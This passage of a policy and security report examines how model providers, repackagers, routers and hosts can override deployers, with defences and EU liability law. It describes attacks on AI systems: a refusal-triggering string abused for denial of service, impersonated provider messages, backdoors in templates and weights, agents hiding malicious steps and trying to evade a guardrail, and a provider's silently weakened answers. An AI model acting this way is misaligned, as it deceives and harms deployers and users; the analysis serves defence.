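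Neumann and colleagues want auditors to examine system prompts routinely. An auditor hired by the deployer can examine only the deployer's own layer unless the provider cooperates.

### What OpenAI reserves for itself

Some provider overrides follow published rules. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 and reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) set out the following levels:

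| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody in a conversation, including OpenAI |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the deployer can replace the defaults |
| User | The end user, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the deployer; the user can replace the defaults |
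| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, attachments, the model's earlier replies | They count only if a higher instruction gives them authority |

One of the Spec's examples is a mathematics tutor whose developer wants it to give hints and never full solutions. These instructions rank third, counting the root level. If a student tells the tutor to ignore them and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. In another example, a developer permits a library assistant to print any book in full, but the model should refuse because respect for creators' rights is a root rule, which overrides the developer's permission.

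Deployers still control most of the model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the new version are defaults that developers and users can change. For example, the model approaches questions objectively by default, but a developer can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

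Under the new version, a preference that the model has inferred from past conversations must also never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). If the tutor's rules forbid full solutions, the model must withhold them even from a student who seemed to like them last week.

The system level is the least predictable part for a deployer. OpenAI can insert system messages above the deployer's instructions, and it warns that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents of the system messages". It promises transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages, but this promise covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It does not cover a deployer that buys access to the model for its own service. Mowshowitz found the principles containing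 this promise unchanged in October 2026.

The Spec describes behaviour that OpenAI is working towards, and OpenAI's models don't always match it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores also cover personality and tone, so they are a poor measure of how often a model gets the order of authority wrong.

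### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes its rules in a document it calls a constitution, which relies more on judgement than on numbered levels. Anthropic distinguishes three "principals" whose wishes its model Claude should take into account: the company itself, the operators (Anthropic's word for deployers) who build on its service, and the end users. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the constitution reproduced on another site, gives Anthropic the highest authority but ties that authority to the company's official decision-making, so an employee who acts alone should not have it.

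Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as of January 2026, lets operators change or restrict Claude's default behaviour and decide how much freedom users have, within limits Anthropic sets. Anthropic can also issue further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. It wants Claude to put these above general helpfulness, although they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Operators cannot override certain protections for users. For example, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

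According to a critique in Lawfare, Anthropic keeps ultimate authority, but the document barely specifies the consequences for developers and users. This is a practical problem for deployers, who need to predict whose instructions will prevail in a conflict. OpenAI's levels make prediction easier, but a system message that the deployer can't read may still decide the outcome.

### Messages that claim to come from the provider

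A provider's authority gives other people a reason to impersonate the provider. A student might paste a note into the chat, supposedly from OpenAI, that permits the tutor to give full solutions. Under the Model Spec, a message's authority depends on its role, regardless of what the text says about who wrote it. The student's note therefore has only a user's authority and cannot override the deployer's rule. The same note in an uploaded worksheet would have no authority.

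Under the Spec, even a genuine system message cannot override root rules. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message puts the model in a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule.

Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking with Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude can be less suspicious if the message asks it to be more careful, because it would usually follow such a request from an ordinary user.

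These rules help against impostors who can only type or upload text, but not against an intruder on the provider's servers, who can label any text as a system message. Claude cannot check from inside a conversation whether an instruction went through Anthropic's official processes.

### The test string that stopped conversations

Anthropic once published a fixed string of characters that triggered a classifier refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one.

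Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how others could misuse the string. An attacker only had to place it in text that Claude would read, such as a support ticket, a log file or a shared chat, and Claude would stop answering. If the application resent the stored conversation with each new message, every later reply also failed until someone removed the string. A student could have shut down a tutor shared by a whole class, and a customer could have stopped an automated compliance check of their own messages. Frichette lists malware among the places where the technique had already appeared.

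Some people used the string defensively. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the site so that Claude would stop when it read one. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when it was formatted as code. Frichette's claim that the string worked anywhere in the model's input may therefore be too broad, at least for web pages.

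Like a backdoor trigger, the string was a fixed input that made the service disregard the deployer's instructions. But Anthropic had documented it, so deployers could filter it out of incoming text, though attackers could read the documentation too. The mistake was to accept a test command from any text in the conversation, when a separate setting controlled by the deployer would have served the same purpose. Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026 and that the string no longer works.

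### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

A month later, Anthropic announced interventions that would be invisible to its customers. Its launch post for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, listed three kinds of restricted requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Anthropic sent those requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

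Section 1.5 of the model's system card, a safety document, described a fourth kind of request, for help in developing the most advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through three of the five methods above: modifying the prompt, steering the activations or applying a small fine-tuned change to the weights.

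Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic affected within those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% or more of their requests would have been affected. For heavier users the share would be lower.

According to the card, Anthropic imposed the restriction because recent models could speed up the development of new ones, and because it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break those terms.

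Neither reason explains the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that the secrecy may have made the restriction harder to evade. Some programs search for jailbreaks by sending thousands of variations of a request and keeping those that a classifier doesn't flag. Such a program can tell immediately from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed, but it gets very little information from a slightly worse answer. But the essay points out that, by that reasoning, Anthropic should also have hidden its cybersecurity safeguards, where misuse seems more dangerous.

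For some deployers, this would have been a full override. Suppose a company sold a coding assistant to machine-learning engineers and instructed it to write the fastest training code it could. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request, the assistant would have written worse code without an error message, and customers would probably have blamed the company. The safeguard also fit poorly with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should not present a watered-down answer as its best work.

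Researchers and developers objected within hours. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote that he was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that conflicts with its maker's goals. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told her. The change was in place by the next day, and the affected requests went to Opus 4.8 like the others.

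The hidden version so lasted about two days at most. Anthropic's 0.03% figure was a forecast, and outsiders could not check how many requests the safeguards changed in that time.

### Markers in Claude Code

In another case, Anthropic used the system prompt to send itself information. Claude Code, its coding tool, runs on the user's computer and writes part of the prompt sent to the model. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes a feature that a Reddit user found in versions of the program starting with one from 2 April 2026. If the user's requests went through a proxy, a server that relays traffic, Claude Code checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory.

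The program recorded the results in the sentence that tells the model today's date. It changed the format of the date and swapped the apostrophe for a nearly identical character. Users would not notice the difference, but Anthropic could read it on its servers. The release notes did not mention the check, and the program stored the relevant code in scrambled form.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called it an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one. After the complaints, he announced that the next day's release would remove it.

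The markers were covert signalling, not an override, because they gave Anthropic information about the user without giving the model a new instruction. The Decoder reports no difference in how Claude answered flagged users. Still, a server could use such a signal to decide when to refuse a request or switch models. The Reddit user could find the markers because Claude Code runs on customers' own machines. Fable's hidden safeguards ran on Anthropic's servers, and the public learned of them because Anthropic described them in the system card.

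### Why providers want the last word

The main argument for provider overrides is that deployers can be careless or malicious too. Almost anyone can open an account and write a system prompt. If the deployer's instructions were final, a criminal could get the model's help with a weapon by becoming a deployer. A provider can set minimum rules for every service built on its model and can see patterns of misuse across many customers. It can also block a new jailbreak for all of them at once, which the maker of a downloadable model can't do.

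Overrides can also protect end users, who usually can't read the deployer's instructions. The minimum protections in Anthropic's constitution serve this purpose.

Providers may also override a deployer's instructions to meet legal duties, and they can do so openly. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, if local law forces the model to leave out something OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in each reply what type of information is missing and why.

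All of this supports firm limits on deployers, but most of it doesn't support hiding them. A visible refusal still denies a criminal help with the weapon. Secrecy is useful mainly against people who would keep adjusting their requests until one got through, and its value depends on how well they can recognise a deliberately weakened answer. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected a well-funded laboratory to learn the pattern within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full ability could tell the difference.

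### Why deployers object

Deployers rely on the behaviour they have tested. The tutor's owner may promise a school that the service gives only hints, and an unannounced change to the model can break that promise. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's unannounced changes to Claude Code made it perform worse.

Hidden interventions also make mistakes harder to correct, because users who don't know that a classifier has flagged their request won't complain. When a classifier wrongly refuses a request, users can see the refusal and complain, and the provider can adjust the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such complaints with improving Anthropic's classifiers.

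The uncertainty affects even people whose requests the provider never alters. Researchers who work on AI safety often train models themselves, and according to the same essay, many of them could not tell whether Fable's safeguards would apply to their work and hesitated to use Fable at all. To them, a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary bad one.

Providers often sell products that compete with those of their deployers, so a restriction imposed on safety grounds can also hold back a rival. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made this objection to the Fable safeguards, writing that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour.

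Anthropic's stated concern about speeding up less careful developers may be sincere, but a company that cared only about its market position might have chosen the same restriction, so the restriction is no evidence of the motive. Anthropic's consumer terms add to the suspicion because, as the essay quotes them, they forbid using its services to develop any competing product, including any AI model.

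OpenAI's Model Spec has a root rule that bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. The rule keeps a model from pushing paid upgrades on its own initiative, but it doesn't govern what the company does with classifiers or updates to the weights.

### How far disclosure helps

Much of the anger over Fable was about silence, so disclosure might settle the dispute, depending on what the provider discloses. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though in one section of a very long document and not in the launch post. A company that read the document could decide not to buy the service, but could not tell from it whether a particular answer had been weakened.

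A notice with each affected reply is more useful because the deployer can then try another model, warn its customer or appeal the decision. The deployer can also separate the marked replies from the rest, which keeps its tests meaningful. The provider doesn't have to publish how the classifier works or which inputs trigger it. The test string is a good reason not to publish a working input, since every reader of the documentation could use it.

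Notices help people who search for jailbreaks by showing them when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers. Most deployers are probably still better off with notices, because they can recover from a refusal they know about. A provider that faces a determined attacker might reasonably prefer silence, and the case for silence is strongest where a single successful attack could do great harm. Fable's hidden safeguards were a poor candidate for silence because they also covered ordinary engineering work.

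Disclosure does less to answer the argument about competition. After the reversal, a deployer that built training tools still got a weaker model for that work than Anthropic's own staff could use. Anthropic disclosed this in the notice, but whether it should have the power to give deployers a weaker model is a separate question.

A deployer also can't verify that the disclosure is complete, because it can count only the interventions it is notified of. To learn about others, it depends on the provider's honesty, an employee who speaks out, or an auditor with access to the servers.

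## Which party can prevent or limit each kind of override

A control works only if the party that applies it has access to whatever it protects. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, match seven kinds of attacker to defences. They list signatures, scanning and reproducible builds against someone who tampers with model files, and audit logs, access control and approval workflows against an insider or operator with privileged access. They don't specify who has to apply each defence. A hosting company keeps its own audit logs, so an honest one can use them to catch a dishonest employee, but a deployer can't use them to catch a dishonest hosting company.

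The table below assigns the main controls to parties according to what each party can access. "Contain" means a party can't stop or find the override but can limit the damage.

| Point of access | Provider | Hub or repackager | Router or host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prevent: vet training data and staff access | Detect some: scan uploads, record how each compressed copy came about | Prevent swapped files: check signatures before loading | Detect some: run backdoor scanners. Contain the rest |
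| Files shipped with the weights | Detect: sign every file, so that a change shows | Prevent: hold back unfamiliar templates for review | Prevent: load the provider's own template | Prevent: compare or replace the template |
| Path of requests and replies | Detect: sign replies, so that a change shows | No access | Prevent: run the router in attested hardware | Prevent: connect directly. Otherwise contain |
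| Provider's own servers | Prevent: restrict staff changes, and disclose intended ones | No access | Contain: switch to another provider when the deployer asks | Detect broad changes: repeat the same tests. Contain the rest |

Every entry assumes that the party in that column is honest, so a hosting company's own controls do not protect a deployer from that company. The only ways the table lists for a deployer to prevent an override are checking the shipped files and avoiding routers.

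### Signing a model

A signature lets a deployer check that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. It works in five steps:

1. The publisher computes a digital fingerprint H(fᵢ) of every file fᵢ in the package, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
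2. It puts all the fingerprints in a list L and uses a private key to compute a signature over the whole list.
3. It publishes the list and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The deployer downloads everything, computes the fingerprints again and compares them with L.
5. The deployer checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and rejects the model if this check or any fingerprint fails.

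The deployer must also specify whose signature it expects. Anyone can sign a file, so a repackager can validly sign an altered model. In *Signature verification*, IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM address. The list of signed files must also be complete. The split backdoor of Arif and colleagues got past a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper script and its settings.

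A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files, but not that the holder was honest or knew what the files contained. The provider in the tutoring scenario could sign its own backdoored weights, and every deployer's check would succeed. An honest provider would unknowingly sign backdoored weights if a data supplier had poisoned its training data, and anyone who stole the key could sign anything.

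Checking a model file takes time because the computer must read every byte. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify the largest models, those of a terabyte or more, at every stage of their lifecycle. Each change to a model also requires a new signature. The paper proposes moving the work to graphics chips and storing fingerprints in a tree, so that after a change the computer rechecks only the affected branches. For a tutor whose model file is a few gigabytes, the check is quick enough to run at every start.

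Some large publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when they are uploaded. These examples don't show what share of downloaded models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number, that dedicated tools improved their quality, and that maintainers who started signing tended to continue. A hub is in a good position to require signatures and provide signing tools.

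### Rebuilding a compressed model

The provider's signature doesn't cover compressed copies, because compression changes their fingerprints. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now determine much of what typical users can run. They can sign their copies, but that doesn't prove that they started from the provider's weights and only compressed them.

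Software engineers address a similar problem with reproducible builds. They publish the source code and the build instructions, and anyone can then build the program again and check that every byte matches. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass this test. They asked how many compressed models would. Their description of a compressed file Q is

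Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the compression program and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part, the calibration data C record which weights matter most, and M contains the chat template and other parts that aren't weights. E is the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found a suitable file in 198. None recorded the full build environment, for which the GGUF format has no field. By the more generous of two counts, 148 lacked only this information.

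The environment affects the result through rounding. Some processors compute a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This small difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. One compiler setting removed the difference between the two test machines, with no clear loss of quality.

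The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. The information on the models' pages was enough to rebuild only one. When they also copied the exact recipe from the published file and chose the right rounding setting, seven of the eight matched on a standard PC processor. They had to use the publisher's calibration data. When they recomputed that data from the same text for one model, the values came out slightly different, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the compressed file.

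The score of 0 out of 198 reflects poor records more than uncheckable files. Someone willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three of them. But a near match doesn't rule out tampering, because ordinary differences between environments could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped the statistical test altogether. BadEngram needed to change only 0.019% of a model's parameters to plant a working backdoor.

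An exact match rules out changes by the repackager but not by the provider. Improving the records is mostly up to parties other than the deployer. The maintainers of GGUF could add the missing field, repackagers could fill it in, and a hub could mark the files that an independent party has rebuilt. Until then, a deployer that wants to rule out changes by a repackager has to compress the provider's weights itself.

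### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licence. It can't show that any of these is safe, but it is useful once somebody discovers a problem. For example, if researchers find a trigger in a base model, a deployer with complete lists can quickly tell which of its services use that model, including those that run a fine-tuned version under another name.

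Public information is often too incomplete for this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, which scores each list by the fields it can fill. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.70. Basic fields such as the serial number were always complete, but the fields on data, evaluation and limitations averaged 19.51%. About 39% of the lists named a dataset, and only 211 models had a description with any real content.

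Erfan and colleagues created these lists themselves, so the scores measure how much publishers disclose, not how many publishers issue a bill of materials. A high score doesn't rule out an override, since some points are for matters such as environmental impact. Batzolis and colleagues add that attackers can forge a list, or use a very detailed one to help choose a target.

Organisations may also overrate their own records. In a survey commissioned by JFrog (2026), which sells software-security tools, 59% reported full visibility of where their software came from, but 48% needed a week or more to produce proof for an audit. If checking a coding agent takes that long, the agent could be sending out passwords in the meantime.

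### Pinned versions and notices of change

A deployer pins a model by using one exact version until it decides to change. With a downloaded model, it can record the fingerprint of every file and set its software not to start if one doesn't match. It should also pin the program that runs the model and any gateway. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage of a model's life because updates often install automatically, without review, through a channel the deployer already trusts. A deployer that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have automatically installed the two malicious versions that attackers published in March 2026.

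Pinning a hosted model depends on a promise from the provider. The deployer may be able to request a dated version by name, but it can't compute the fingerprint of a model it never receives. The version name also may not cover the provider's hidden instructions, its classifiers or its rules for switching models. A notice of change should cover all of these. Two of the three methods behind Fable's hidden safeguards changed the prompt or the activations, so a notice limited to new weights would not have covered them.

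Notice is most useful if it arrives early enough for the deployer to test the new version next to the old one. But a provider that discovers a dangerous jailbreak has good reason to block it immediately and explain afterwards. A deployer that pins an old model keeps that model's known weaknesses, and the old model may be worse than its successor at following the system prompt.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

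OWASP writes its guidance largely for application developers. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It says that authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM" and must run in software whose decisions are predictable and auditable.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks keeps this approach. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task requires) rose from sixth place to third, while supply-chain risks fell from third to fourth. A vote among practitioners makes up three quarters of the ranking's weight, and 7,714 recorded incidents make up the rest. The ranking is a poor guide to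 how often providers or routers override deployers, because deployers can't report overrides they never notice.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to turn OWASP's advice on agents into rules that software enforces while an agent runs.

Batzolis and colleagues compared the European Union's AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They found that none of the three links its requirements to specific stages of a model's life. When they made those links themselves, they found that requirements to produce evidence, such as documents and logs, fall mostly on distribution and use. The most important choices, about data and training, come earlier, where regulators see least. A deployer could therefore complete all its paperwork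 and still know nothing about how the provider trained the model.

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) agree that existing security frameworks need additions for language models. But they trace excessive agency to weaknesses that web developers have known about for years, such as failing to check whether a user may perform an action. Deployers can fix these weaknesses themselves.

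### Limits outside the model

Least privilege means that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. If the model using that tool has a backdoor, an attacker can use it to delete records. A read-only account prevents this whatever the model outputs. A tool acting for a user should use that user's permissions, and the system receiving its requests should check whether each one is allowed.

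A deployer can also keep untrusted text away from any component that can act. For example, an agent with no tools might read students' uploads and pass only a few fixed fields, such as a payment number and an amount, to the component that can act. An instruction hidden in a worksheet then never reaches that component as text. This helps most against outsiders. If the model itself is hostile, it can put false values in the fields, so ordinary code still has to check them.

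A deployer can require a person to approve consequential actions. OWASP recommends building this step into the tool, so that the model can't skip it. The approval screen should show the actual action, taken from the deployer's own records, rather than the model's summary, because several of the backdoored agents described earlier left the malicious step out of their summaries. People who must approve hundreds of harmless actions a day will stop reading them, so a deployer should require approval only for actions that could do real damage.

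Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested an automatic check on the assumption that the model is hostile and knows all the rules. The agent must express each action as a precise logical formula before it can act. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the action with fixed safety rules Φ. If s is the current state of the system and δ(s, a) its state after action a, the checker permits a only if

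δ(s, a) satisfies Φ.

The check is applied to the resulting state, so an agent can't evade a limit by splitting one large transfer into several small ones. In tests on money transfers, models tried this and also tried to change the rules, but no attack succeeded. The checker didn't block any legitimate transfers, and its core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In another test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to get data out of a simulated company network and then gave up.

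By that measure, the protection didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, whereas the prompt-based warning that Fogel and colleagues tested stopped the agent from completing any. But even without false alarms, an agent may fail a task because it doesn't put a permitted action into the required form. Money transfers also suit this method unusually well, since the rules can be written using numbers and account names. Rules for an agent that edits software or answers email would be much harder to write, and the agent would probably fail more tasks. The proof covers only the written rules, and it assumes that the agent can't reach the checker or act without it.

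### A tutor that can issue refunds

Suppose the deployer of the mathematics tutor gives it a tool for refunding lesson fees. The system prompt tells the model to refund only students who qualify, but the deployer doesn't rely on that. A refund works like this:

1. The student asks for a refund, and the model returns a tool call with a payment number and an amount x.
2. The deployer's payment code takes the student's identity from the login, ignoring anything the model wrote about it, and checks that the payment belongs to that student.
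3. It looks up the amount paid p, earlier refunds of that payment r, and the total refunded to all students that day d. It continues only if 0 < x ≤ p − r and d + x ≤ D, where D is a daily limit.
4. If x is above $50, a member of staff sees the payment record and must approve the refund.
5. The code returns the money to the card that paid, and records the transaction.

If the daily limit D is $500, even a completely hostile model can't pay out more than $500 a day. If nobody checks the records over a weekend, the loss is at most $1,000. The next table shows which controls still work when one of the other parties is hostile.

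| Control | Hostile weights | Altered template | Hostile router | Hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule in the system prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Provider's signature on the files | Fails if the provider signed the backdoor | Holds if it covers the template | No help | Fails, because the deployer can't see which files run |
| Attested router | No help | No help | Holds | No help |
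| Limits in the payment code | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Staff approval based on payment records | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last two rows are true only if the other parties can't access the payment code or its key. If the deployer put the key to its payment service in the system prompt, a router could read it and issue refunds without going through the checks. The code should also run under a separate account, ideally on a separate machine, so that a malicious wrapper script or a model with a command tool can't read the key or change the limits.

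Even then, a student who knows a secret trigger could get back the fee for lessons they had already taken. The payment code can prevent this if it checks attendance records. It can't determine whether a complaint that a lesson was badly explained is justified, so the deployer must either have a person decide or accept some undeserved refunds below the limit. A hostile model could also refuse refunds to students who qualify, so students need another way to ask.

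These limits do not protect the tutor's ordinary answers. The deployer could check each derivative with an algebra program on its own machine, but it has no equally simple way to detect an explanation that is subtly misleading or favours one publisher's textbook.

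## Who is responsible in law and contract

A deployer that can't prevent an override may recover its losses from someone else, or may have to pay for a fault it did not cause. Suppose the company behind the mathematics tutor sells it in the European Union as a desktop program that can open and save worksheets. The tutor runs on a compressed model from a hub, and the volunteer who repackaged the model hid an instruction in its chat template. When a student types a certain ordinary phrase, the instruction makes the tutor delete the family's photos and send their card details to a stranger.

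### The AI Act

In the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system. A company is the "provider" of an AI system if it builds a service on another firm's model and sells it under its own name, as the tutor's company does.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including through poisoned data or pre-trained components. Annex III lists systems for evaluating what students have learned as high-risk, so the tutor would probably qualify if a school used it for grading, but probably not if a family bought it for homework.

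These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply even to the grading tutor in December 2026.

Article 25, which follows the same timetable, divides responsibility along the supply chain. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from this requirement. The tutor's company has no agreement with the volunteer and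 may not know the volunteer's name.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Article 53 requires providers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers in that category to test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These rules don't require providers to sign their files or announce every change to a hosted service.

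The volunteer changed the model's behaviour, but probably isn't a model provider under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider if

C_mod > C_orig / 3,

where C_orig is the computation used to train the original model and C_mod the computation used to modify it. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. Planting a backdoor by training the same model on 10 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times too little. Altering a template takes no training at all.

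The threshold spares thousands of small developers paperwork meant for large laboratories, which is a reasonable aim. But it is based on effort, and most of the attacks described so far take very little effort.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. This includes the desktop tutor, but generally not a tutor that runs purely as a website. The law takes effect in stages, and only the reporting duties apply in December 2026.

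Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident in its product must report it to the authorities in three steps:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within a month of that notification.

It must also inform affected users. Deleted photos and stolen card details very likely count as a severe incident, so the tutor's company would have to report it even though someone else caused it. The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. That may take a while because the hidden instruction never appears in the company's stored conversations.

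From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build other people's components, including free ones, into a product. A company that never compared the template with the original would struggle to show due diligence. Manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever maintains that component. Here the volunteer who maintains the template is the attacker, so a company that followed the rule literally would tell the attacker that it had discovered the attack.

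A volunteer who publishes files outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer under this law.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had to adopt national laws implementing it by that date. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, does not mention software. The new one covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

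Only some kinds of harm count:

| What the altered template causes | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Deleted files used for work | No |
| Money taken with the stolen card details | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Wrong answers and a failed examination | No |

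For losses it does not cover, the family would need another basis, such as contract law, data-protection law or national negligence rules. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

The family can claim compensation for the photos from the tutor's company. The altered template was in the product when the company sold it, and the involvement of an outside attacker does not reduce the company's liability. In most member states, the company could argue in its defence that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence should fail for a template, because an engineer can find the change by comparing two text files. The defence would be much more plausible, and the family's claim weaker, if the provider had hidden the attack better by training a trigger into the weights, since the best published method for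 recovering such triggers uses the poisoned training data.

The other parties are less exposed. The original provider supplied a sound template, which someone else replaced. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Although the exclusion normally protects honest volunteers, a court might decide that it was not meant to cover publishing a file in order to steal from people. A volunteer who did that could also face criminal charges and ordinary claims for damages. The hub is probably safe as long as it only stores the file and does not know that the file is malicious. Fogel and colleagues' 2025 warning to Hugging Face described a method rather than reporting a particular file.

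If the company pays, it can try to recover the money from the volunteer. That right is worth little against an anonymous account.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts considered whether a provider's influence over its model makes the provider a security risk to its customer, in this case the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

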